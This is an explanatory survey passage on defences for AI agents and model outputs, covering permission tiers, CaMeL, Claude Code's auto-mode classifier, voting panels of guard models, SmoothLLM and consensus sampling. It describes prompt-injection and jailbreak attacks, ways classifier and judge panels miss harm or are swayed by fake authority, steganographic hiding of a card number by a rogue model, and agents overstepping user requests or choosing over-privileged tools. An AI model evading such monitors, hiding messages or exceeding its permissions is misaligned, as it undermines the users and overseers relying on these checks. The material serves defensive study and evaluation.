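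The software checks tiers when someone installs an agent. If a readonly agent's definition includes a writing tool, the installation fails. After installation, enforcement depends on the coding program. Claude Code, for example, rejects calls to tools outside the agent's list, but several other programs enforce little or nothing. Madatha found that the checks caught deliberately planted violations, but did not measure whether the tiers prevent harm or slow developers down.

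Such a scheme would at least make permissions explicit. In a survey of public GitHub repositories, Madatha found that fewer than 1 percent of agent configuration files declared any permission limits. This estimate is rough because it rests on 31 positive cases and an unreliable detection method.

### Fixing the plan in advance: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, restricts the order of an agent's actions as well as the actions themselves. It turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any untrusted material. For the email assistant, the program would read the inbox, summarise the messages, and send the summary to Maya and Tom. A hidden instruction may still distort the summary, but it can't add a step that emails the other contacts. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it can go.

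This works well when the request determines the plan. An order to pay a bill in a named file, for instance, always takes the same two steps. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL nearly eliminated successful attacks on AgentDojo while still completing many tasks. But by the paper's count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 60 shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks that can't be planned fully in advance. For example, a checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, or a shop may email a code. Each task contains at least one such helpful instruction from a third party, so an agent that ignores all outside instructions will fail. The tasks average 7.1 steps and 33 available tools, compared with 3.5 steps and 20 tools in AgentDojo. Combining the tasks with 28 attacks gives 560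 test cases.

The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o. The first two columns of figures give the percentage of tasks completed (higher is better), and the last gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded (lower is better).

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Tool filter | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
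| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |

CaMeL's perfect security score is meaningless here because it completed no tasks, with or without attacks, on any of the four models in the main comparison. An agent that fails before it reaches the shop isn't exposed to the attacks there. The tool filter asks a model to choose the necessary tools at the start and removes the rest, but it often removed tools that the agent needed later. DRIFT also makes an initial plan but has a second component that can approve departures from it. It did best of the four defences but lost nearly half of the tasks that the undefended agent completed.

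Progent's poor result is the most surprising, since it is designed to adapt. Li and colleagues found that it struggled to assign the right permissions among so many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful. Automatic narrowing may have contributed, because only an expansion can restore a permission removed by mistake. The choice of model also mattered. When there were no attacks, Progent with Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 25.0 percent of tasks, about half the undefended rate.

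Li and colleagues instructed the agents in their test never to ask the user for confirmation, so the results may not apply where a person can approve exceptions. They cite Progent under its original title, so they may have tested a version without the solver. All the attacks used one well-known template, which they concede is weak against the newest models. The low attack success rates are therefore less reliable than the losses of completed work.

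### Prompts that users almost always approve

If a strict policy blocks a legitimate action, the system can ask the user to approve it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before running most commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these prompts, a figure Parkinson and colleagues cite. It also describes how people stop paying attention after many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent.

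Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

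The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But a safeguard that failed about six times in seven would still be weak even if real users were twice as attentive.

Many users also remove the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had created a standing rule to allow certain shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5 percent allowed every shell command and another 43 percent had rules with nearly the same effect, such as permission to run any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks turned off.

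### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, replaces most prompts with a model that decides whether to allow an action. A proposed action passes through up to three levels:

1. Tools that only read or search run immediately, as do actions covered by a user's narrow standing rules. Auto mode suspends standing rules broad enough to run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the current project also run immediately, because the developer can review and reverse them.
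3. A classifier examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first decides whether to allow or block each action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks, the model evaluates the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower stage runs only occasionally.

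The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. It also removes the output of tools, where injections usually appear. The agent still reads that output, so a separate detector scans it and adds a warning if it finds a likely attack.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped a user's request, and 1,000 invented attempts to leak data. The table shows the error rates in percent.

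| Version | Ordinary actions blocked | Real oversteps missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5 | 6.6 | 1.8 |
| Both stages | 0.4 | 17.0 | 5.7 |

The second stage prevents about 810 unnecessary blocks per 10,000 actions, but it roughly triples the share of dangerous actions that get through. The 17 percent figure is based on about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

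In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a project) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Such misjudgements are harder to fix than a missing rule, since people rarely spell out everything they would object to.

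After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. The decision returns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task.

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Auto mode had blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed. This comparison strongly favours auto mode, but the commands were chosen to be clearly dangerous, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

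Outside companies also tested auto mode, under arrangements with Anthropic. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI safety, wrote synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Trajectory Labs made 720 injection attempts against recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09 percent succeeded when the same models ran with no permission checks, so this result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, not against auto mode.

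### Agents that choose broader tools than they need

Permission rules would matter less if agents already chose the least privileged tool that could do the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. Each of their 544 scenarios gives an agent three lower-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which can complete the task. For example, to answer a question about the user's schedule, an agent might choose between a tool that reads only the calendar and one that opens the whole workspace, including email and files.

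The researchers also made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, with errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a higher-privilege tool within five turns while it still had an untried lower-privilege one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30 percent of cases. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10 percent for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

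These rates combine first choices with choices made after a failure. GPT-5.2 chose a higher-privilege tool first in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying one narrower tool, and in 35 after trying two. A person whose first two tools had failed might well do the same, so the overall rate overstates any simple preference for higher privileges. The behaviour is still a security problem, because connections often fail and a brief fault is a poor reason to give the model access to someone's whole workspace.

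General safety training didn't reliably reduce over-privileged choices. One method cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmfulness score on a test of dangerous requests from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Refusing dangerous requests is a different skill from choosing the less privileged of two legitimate tools. Instructions to prefer low privileges helped somewhat, though less after tools had failed. Training aimed directly at over-privileged choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0 percent with little loss of general ability.

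A rate of 27 percent is still far too high for an agent to run without external rules. The results also raise a doubt about Progent, because it relies on a language model to judge which permissions a task needs, and a model that tends to choose tools with broad permissions might also write broad policies. Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### Choosing between strict and broad rules

Permissions can be too strict or too broad. CaMeL's fixed plans stopped every attack in AgentDyn but also kept the agent from completing any tasks, while the broad GitHub token lets an agent do nearly any task but leaves nearly all theft possible. Approval prompts are meant to let users make exceptions to a strict policy, but users who approve almost everything do extra work for a policy that is in effect broad.

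The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A developer can allow file edits that are easy to undo, as auto mode does, and reserve strict rules for payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. Blocking a payment usually just delays it, while money sent to a thief may be impossible to recover. Under this approach, the email assistant can freely access the morning's messages but can send messages only to recipients on a fixed list.

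How an assistant asks for approval probably matters too. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of its plans, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been turned down for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections suggest that people do read plans. An assistant that asks once, before it opens any mail, whether Maya and Tom should be the only recipients may get a more considered answer than one that asks before every message. It also asks before an attacker can influence the question.

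Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement, which they have not yet tested. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more for a limited time, drawing on a budget that refills gradually. In one suggested scale, permission to read uses 1 unit, to write 3 and to administer 9. These amounts rise as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of permissions, and the agent can compare them before choosing a tool. Because borrowed permissions expire, one careless approval would do less lasting damage.

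Their main example of a forbidden combination is access to untrusted text, private data and an outside channel in the same session. Forbidding this combination would have prevented the GitHub theft, but it would also rule out the email assistant, which reads strangers' messages in a private inbox and then sends mail. The assistant could still write the summary, but the user would have to send it to Maya and Tom herself.

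## Panels of models that vote on an answer: AutoDefense

Permission rules limit what an agent can do, but they can't tell whether a written explanation is dangerous. Consensus filtering gives that decision to a panel, made up of several models or of one model in several roles. (A related method, consensus sampling, compares the probabilities that different models assign to an answer instead of asking for verdicts.)

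### How AutoDefense judges an answer

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, divided the judgement among several agents. In the full version, an answer goes through five steps:

1. The input agent puts the answer into a template that includes OpenAI's content policy.
2. The intention analyser describes what the answer seems meant to achieve.
3. The prompt analyser guesses which plain requests could have produced it.
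4. The judge reads both analyses and declares the answer valid or invalid.
5. The output agent releases a valid answer unchanged and replaces an invalid one with a fixed refusal.

The agents never receive the user's prompt, because a jailbreak in it might work on them too. Suppose the homework helper has written its play about a maths teacher, and the school has put its rule in the template. The prompt analyser reads only the play and might guess that the user asked for the answer to question 4. The judge can then apply the school's rule to that plain request.

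Zeng and colleagues also tried a two-agent version, in which one agent does both analyses, and a one-agent version that does everything in a single reply. In each test, the same model played all the roles. A single judge decides after reading the other agents' notes, so AutoDefense doesn't hold a vote either.

The main test defended GPT-3.5 against a jailbreak applied to 390 harmful questions, each answered five times. It also used 1,000 harmless answers to measure false refusals. Without a defence, 55.7 percent of the attacks succeeded. The table gives results in percent for five of the nine models used as agents.

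| Model playing the agents | Attack success, 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents | False refusals, 1 agent | 2 agents | 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 17.2 | 40.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 11.7 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 13.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4 | 12.9 | 14.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.3 | 22.0 | 22.8 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

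The paper's headline result is the 8.0 percent attack success rate for three agents running on Llama 2 13B. Zeng and colleagues conclude that more agents help in most situations, but in their full results, going from one agent to three raised attack success for five of the nine models. Only Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 33B improved on both measures. For the other seven, extra agents made the system either stricter or more lenient, much as moving the threshold of a single classifier would.

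Adding Llama Guard as a fourth agent helped more. With Llama 2 7B in the other roles, false refusals fell from 37.3 to 6.8 percent, although attack success rose from 3.1 to 11.1 percent. The four-agent version gave about the same protection as the one-agent version, with far fewer false refusals.

The agents work in sequence, so each one adds to the delay. On one Nvidia H100 processor, Llama 2 13B averaged 2.8 seconds with one agent, 5.5 with two and 7.0 with three.

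### Later tests of AutoDefense and voting agents

In *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wit and Pang (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 in every role and added two jailbreaks. They collected 390 answers for each jailbreak and used a grader based on GPT-4.1 to decide which were harmful.

| Jailbreak | Harmful answers | Released by 1, 2 and 3 agents | Harmless answers | Blocked by 1, 2 and 3 agents |
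|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterDan | 116 | 5, 29, 31 | 274 | 200, 26, 3 |
| JB | 215 | 6, 82, 139 | 175 | 110, 40, 19 |
| Original AutoDefense attack | 190 | 5, 36, 41 | 200 | 27, 7, 2 |

In every comparison, adding agents let more harmful answers through. The abstract nevertheless credits multi-agent systems with better resistance to jailbreaks, "especially by reducing false negatives". In this paper a false negative is a harmless answer that the system blocks, so reducing them makes the system more useful but no more secure. Even that gain may be smaller than it looks, because every answer in the test is a reply to a jailbreak. Many of the harmless answers are therefore probably refusals, and the user loses nothing when the system replaces one refusal with another.

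JB makes the model reply twice, once normally and once as an unrestricted character, so many answers open with a refusal and then comply. The three-agent version let through 65 percent of the harmful answers. Wit and Pang suggest that dividing the task keeps the agents from considering the answer as a whole. Some of the grader's labels are debatable, however. For example, it labelled a list of programming languages common in malware as harmful, whereas the intention analyser classed the list as educational and the judge agreed.

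AutoDefense is still a standard comparison for newer systems, such as the one in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). *CourtGuard* (2026) tested a different baseline, in which several agents vote, on nine types of attack. The voting baseline's accuracy ranged from 48 to 100 percent when its agents ran on Llama-70B. WildGuard, a single trained guard model, never fell below 82 percent, so a vote among general-purpose models is not necessarily better than one model trained for the job.

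### Three judges and three voting rules

Suppose three independent judges each miss 10 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flag 5 percent of harmless ones. If q is the probability that one judge flags an answer, the probability that exactly j of the three flag it is:

P(j flags) = C(3, j) · qʲ · (1 − q)³⁻ʲ

C(3, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges from three. The value of q is 0.9 for harmful answers and 0.05 for harmless ones.

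If a single flag blocks the answer, a harmful answer gets through only when all three judges miss it, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. A harmless answer survives only if all three accept it, so the system wrongly blocks 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3 percent. Under majority voting, a harmful answer gets through if two or three judges miss it:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

| Flags needed to block | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
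|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two (majority) | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

The majority rule misses fewer harmful answers than a single judge and blocks fewer harmless ones. The one-flag rule misses even less harm, but when harmful answers are rare, this gain is small compared with the number of extra harmless answers it blocks. If 100 answers in 100,000 are harmful, it stops between two and three more of them than the majority rule would, and blocks about 13,500 more harmless answers. Requiring three flags makes sense only where blocking a harmless answer is worse than missing a harmful one, which is an unusual priority for a safety filter.

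### Combining real guard models

Real guard models vary widely in how many harmful cases they catch. On malware-related material in *Poly-Guard* (2025), Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught 82.5 percent of harmful cases and WildGuard caught 81.6 percent, while the smallest version of Google's ShieldGemma caught none. If a developer put these three on a panel with majority voting, Llama Guard 2 and WildGuard would both have to flag a harmful answer to block it, because ShieldGemma would flag none. If the two models' errors were independent, the panel would miss 33 percent of harmful cases, nearly twice as many as either model alone.

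Some of the differences come from the rules each model learned. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 detected essentially none of the jailbreak prompts it was tested on. Most of these prompts told a model to ignore its instructions, which none of Llama Guard's 14 categories covers. A split vote may therefore reflect different policies among the judges rather than a borderline answer.

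*LLM Safety From Within* (2026) combined classifiers that read the internal activations of two developers' models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The researchers trained a small network to weigh the classifiers' outputs instead of counting votes. The best combination reached 87.7 percent on F1, a score that here penalises both missed harm and false alarms, compared with 86.7 percent for the best single classifier. That gain is small for at least twice the computation. Mixing the two developers' models tended to work better than pairing models from the same family.

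Researchers also use panels to grade answers after a test. In *Safety in Batches?* (2026), an attack counts as successful if at least two of three guard models, Llama Guard 4, WildGuard and BeaverDam, label the answer harmful. The guard models receive the original harmful request because the disguised version might confuse them. A live filter doesn't have the original request, so AutoDefense tries to reconstruct it.

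Grading panels still make mistakes. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the industry consortium MLCommons reports that the error rate of its ensemble of evaluators remains above target. This is partly why it did not publish each model's results for individual hazards. The ensemble grades answers to jailbreaks, and those answers can be encoded or only partly compliant, so it might do better on everyday traffic.

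Judges that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so the user waits only for the slowest, but this takes more memory. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) describes nine voters from five model families that label harmful German social media posts by majority vote. Running them together takes 50 to 75 gigabytes with compact models and 240 to 530 with the largest ones.

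### Different models make the same mistakes

The voting table assumes that the judges make mistakes independently of one another. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, tested this with six open models from five families, using 200 items from each of six safety datasets. Judging alone, the models wrongly flagged an average of 36.4 percent of harmless items. Requiring four flags out of six reduced this to 21.6 percent, but if the errors had been independent, the rate would have fallen to 8.6 percent. Hu and Qu attribute the gap to some items being difficult for all the models. One dataset, for example, includes the question "How can I kill a Python process?", which is harmless but looks violent.

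The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers general knowledge and hiring rather than safety. It examines how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

| Dataset | Models | Items | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 multiple-choice questions | 42% | 13% |
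| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 multiple-choice questions | 60% | 33% |

A third dataset contained 20 models' ratings of 1,800 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. The researchers compared these with human ratings and again found that the models' errors were strongly correlated.

Having the same developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where that information was available. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed on about 13.5 points more of their shared errors than two average models did. Choosing good judges from different companies therefore doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes. Overlapping training data might explain some of the similarity between companies' models, but Kim and colleagues did not measure it.

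A developer can't use these agreement rates directly in the voting table. A safety judge gives only two verdicts, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. The developer needs to know how often they are wrong on the same answer. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) comes closer to measuring this. It tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between which problems each model in a pair got right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

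To see how much such a correlation matters, suppose 5 percent of harmful answers fool all three judges, perhaps because they use an unfamiliar code. Each judge also independently misses enough of the rest to keep its total miss rate at 10 percent. The correlation between any two judges' misses is then 0.47, within the range in *The ORCA Benchmark*.

| Flags needed to block | Missed with independent errors | Missed with a shared blind spot |
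|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Two | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| Three | 27.1% | 19.2% |

The one-flag rule now misses fifty times as much harm as before and is barely better than a majority vote. An attacker who looked for answers in the blind spot would make it miss even more, because one disguise that works there gets past every judge.

Studies in law and medicine have found similar problems. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, but weaker models outvoting stronger ones may also have contributed. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment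 conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that panels of three medical models sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence.

### SmoothLLM: one model and several altered prompts

SmoothLLM, which Robey, Wong, Hassani and Pappas introduced in 2023, also takes a vote but uses only one model. It makes several copies of the user's prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. It then counts how many replies comply and how many refuse, and returns one from the larger group. The replies vary because the copies do, so SmoothLLM can't correct a mistake that the model makes on every copy.

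The method suits attacks such as GCG, because the strings they append often stop working when a few characters change. An attack that relies on a persuasive story can still work despite many spelling mistakes.

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, which helps the attacker when the attack usually works. Suppose SmoothLLM uses four copies and needs at least three compliant replies before it complies. A fragile string that works on each altered copy with a probability of 20 percent would win the vote only 2.7 percent of the time, while a story that works with a probability of 90 percent would win 94.8 percent of the time.

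Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested SmoothLLM in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, using four copies of the prompt with 10 percent of the characters swapped. Their attack searched for combinations of fluent sentences to put before the harmful request. SmoothLLM reduced the attack's success rate only from 74 to 65 percent on Vicuna-7B and did not reduce it on Llama 2 7B. It also needs a separate reply from the main model for each copy, which is a lot of computation for what it achieved here.

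Voting can also use a single model's repeated answers to the same prompt. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), choosing the most frequent answer improved average accuracy on safety questions for 18 of 20 models. Accuracy hardly changed for models whose answers varied little, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This kind of voting can remove random slips, but it doesn't correct errors that a model makes consistently.

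### When one judge persuades another

Some panels let their models discuss an answer before voting. This can help if one model detects something the others missed, but it can also spread a mistake.

Hu and Qu measured the danger by asking each of six models to judge every item twice. Before the second judgement, the model read a message in which six fictitious reviewers gave the wrong verdict. In a control condition, the reviewers abstained. All six models at first accepted the question "What's the best way to gut a fish?", and all six flagged it after reading that the reviewers considered it unsafe.

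Across the datasets, the wrong message raised the average model's false-flag rate from 56.5 percent in the control condition to 87.5 percent. The panel's rate rose from 43 to 100 percent, meaning it blocked every harmless item. Voting usually corrects the mistakes of a minority of judges, but here most judges were mistaken.

The models were better at resisting pressure to call an item safe. When reviewers disagreed with them, they switched from "safe" to "unsafe" in 75.3 percent of cases, but from "unsafe" to "safe" in only 16.8 percent. This is somewhat reassuring for security, but a claim of authority was more dangerous. When a supposed senior reviewer called a harmful item safe, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned its correct verdict 99.4 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 75.8 percent. Two other models did so about a third of the time, and the last two never did. If these changes of verdict were independent,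 at least three of the six models would switch on about 44 percent of the harmful items that all six had first flagged. With at most three flags left, the panel would release the answer.

Newer models are not consistently more resistant. In a small test on harmless items, the wrong message changed 8 to 20 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, depending on the dataset, and 12 to 58 percent of the later GPT-5.4-mini's. Telling a model to think independently helps only partly, restoring 44 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's changed verdicts. It is safer to have every judge vote before reading the others' opinions. AutoDefense can't do this because its judge relies on the analysts' notes, so an analyst that mistakes a harmful answer for a lesson may mislead the judge.

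### Ties, split votes and missing judges

A panel with an even number of judges needs a rule for ties. Hu and Qu's panel blocks an answer only if at least four of its six members flag it, so it releases the answer when they split three to three. With six independent judges as good as those in the voting table, this rule would miss 1.6 percent of harmful answers, and more than 90 percent of those misses would be ties. Blocking ties would be better for most developers, because it would cut the misses to 0.13 percent while raising the share of harmless answers wrongly blocked from 0.01 to 0.2 percent.

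A three-judge panel could also release answers that all three accept, block those that all three flag, and send the rest to a person or a stronger, slower model. If the judges made errors independently, this would send 27 percent of harmful answers and 14 percent of harmless ones for review. A person couldn't keep up with that on a busy service, but the model might. If the judges shared a blind spot, they would all accept the same harmful answers, and the panel would release them without review.

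Judges can also crash or take too long. Suppose one of three is unavailable and the system normally blocks on two flags. The developer has to decide how to count the missing vote:

| Missing vote counts as | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A flag | 1% | 9.8% |
| Acceptance | 19% | 0.25% |

Counting a judge's missing vote as acceptance is dangerous, especially if an attacker can cause the failure, for example by getting the main model to write an answer too long for that judge to process. Counting it as a flag keeps the protection but could block thousands of harmless answers during a long outage. A spare judge avoids both problems if the developer has tested it as part of the panel. If no spare is available, the system can abstain on risky subjects and let the two remaining judges decide the rest.

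## Releasing only what several models would have written: consensus sampling

Consensus sampling relies on probabilities and tends to release an answer only if enough models could plausibly have written it. It therefore needs no judge of harm, whereas a panel of judges can block only the harm it recognises. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir first described the algorithm in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* in November 2025 and have since revised the paper.

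### Harm that inspection can't find

Steganography hides a message inside ordinary-looking text or images. For example, a model that has seen a user's card number could write a picnic invitation whose word lengths encode the digits. A suspicious reader might work that out, but more advanced schemes use a secret key to choose among words the model could have used anyway. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish the result from ordinary output. Code can contain planted security flaws that are similarly hard to find.

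A guard model or AutoDefense would release the invitation, since nothing in its text is harmful. A response rewriter might destroy the hidden message by accident, but some ways of hiding messages survive paraphrasing.

The models' probabilities contain evidence that the text lacks. The rogue model is very likely to write that exact invitation, while a model without the card number would hardly ever produce the same words. If two models independently write the same answer, releasing it is reasonable even if one of them is malicious, because the other would have written it too. Long answers almost never match word for word, so the algorithm compares probabilities instead of waiting for a match. A language model gives a probability for each next token, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer, even one that another model wrote.

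### The algorithm

The developer chooses k models, the number s of them assumed to be safe, and a maximum number of attempts R. Nobody needs to know which s models are the safe ones. For each prompt, the algorithm follows these steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it write an answer y.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would write y, and sort these from smallest to largest.
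3. Divide the mean of the s smallest probabilities by the mean of all k, and release y with that probability.
4. If y is not released, discard it and start again. After R failed attempts, abstain.

Here are two possible answers with three models, two of them assumed safe (k = 3, s = 2):

| Probabilities from the three models | Mean of the two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|---|
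| 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.001, 0.001, 0.598 | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.005 |

The models draft these two answers equally often, because the mean of all three probabilities is 0.20 in both rows. But the algorithm releases the first answer three times in four. It releases the second only once in 200, because only one model was likely to write it. Whole answers usually have far smaller probabilities than these, but that doesn't affect the chance of release, which depends only on their ratio.

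The algorithm treats a brilliant answer that only one model could find the same way it treats a malicious one. Kalai and colleagues accept losing such answers because the model that produces one might be malicious. They compare this risk to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved and that turned out years later to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

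### Why the risk is limited

Let U be any set of unsafe answers, and let a model's risk be the probability that it writes something in U. Nobody has to list the contents of U, because the proof works for every possible set:

1. On one attempt, the probability of drafting y is the mean of all k probabilities. Multiplying this by the chance of release cancels that mean and leaves the mean of the s smallest probabilities.
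2. Choose any s of the models. The mean of their probabilities for y can't be lower than the mean of the s smallest. This is true of the safest s models, whichever they are.
3. Add up these probabilities over every answer in U. On one attempt, the chance of releasing an unsafe answer is at most the mean risk of the safest s models.
4. There are at most R attempts, so the total chance is at most R times as large.

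The result is:

risk of the system ≤ R × mean risk of the safest s models

If two of three models each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular hidden message, the system's risk with ten attempts (R = 10) is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model produces that message every time. If those two models each had a 10 percent risk instead, the limit would be 100 percent, so the method would guarantee no protection.

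Kalai and colleagues also limit how much hidden information one response can carry. They show that the algorithm behaves as if the safe models wrote R drafts and the unsafe models could influence only which draft, if any, the user receives. This choice has R + 1 possible outcomes, so it can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits. When R = 4, the limit is about 2.3 bits, far fewer than the 67 needed to encode a 20-digit card number.

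### Overlap and abstention

A system that always abstained would satisfy the risk limit too. How often consensus sampling gives an answer depends on the overlap between the safe models. For a set S of models, the overlap is:

Δ(S) = the sum, over every possible answer y, of the smallest probability that any model in S gives to y

Suppose two models choose among three picnic invitations. One model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The smaller probabilities for each invitation are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to an overlap of 0.7. The overlap is 1 for identical models and 0 for models that could never write the same answer.

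Let Z be the probability that one attempt releases any answer at all. The system abstains if all R attempts fail, which has a probability of (1 − Z)ᴿ. With three models, two of them safe, the second-smallest probability for any answer is at least as large as the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. The mean of the two smallest is at least half of the second-smallest. Adding up over all answers shows that Z is at least half the overlap, so:

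probability of abstaining ≤ (1 − Δ(S) / 2)ᴿ

The general version requires a majority of the models to be safe. It divides by s instead of 2 and uses the largest overlap among any k − s + 1 of the safe models. The risk limit holds without a majority, but when s = 1, for example, a malicious model can force the system to abstain.

If the overlap is 0.2, the probability of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ. The table shows the worst case, in which Z is exactly 0.1.

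| Maximum attempts R | Requests with no answer | Simple risk limit | Exact risk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 × | 1.0 × |
| 5 | 59% | 5 × | 4.1 × |
| 10 | 35% | 10 × | 6.5 × |
| 20 | 12% | 20 × | 8.8 × |
| 44 | 1% | 44 × | 9.9 × |

Both limits are multiples of the mean risk of the safest two models. The exact limit is lower because a later attempt happens only if all the earlier ones failed, and its multiple never exceeds 1/Z, which is 10 in this case. Raising R increases the total risk only because the system answers more requests. A released answer is no more dangerous, since every attempt follows the same rule. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the models' distributions could abstain less often without weakening the worst-case limit on risk.

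The last column also gives the average number of drafts per request. If each draft takes four seconds and the system writes them one at a time, a user would wait about 35 seconds on average at R = 20, plus the time the other models take to score each draft.

### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm without language models. Each "answer" was a string of 64 zeros and ones. One safe source chose every bit at random, and the other chose a one with probability 0.52. An unsafe source also wrote random strings, but stored a message of 1 to 16 bits in a secret set of positions. The researchers ran 20,000 trials for each combination of message length and R, with R from 1 to 5.

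Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more strongly than short ones. A random string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of containing a given 16-bit message, but it contains a given one-bit message half the time, so a one-bit message is no sign of an unsafe source. The paper presents the results as charts, but the set-up implies that with the longest message the system abstained in about 56 percent of trials at R = 1 and 6 percent at R = 5.

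The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model from DeepSeek that can generate images as sequences of tokens. The researchers wrote 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and invented a 20-digit card number for each. Two sources generated ordinary images, while the third used a published steganography scheme to hide the card number in its image. The 150 images with hidden numbers looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full number from every one.

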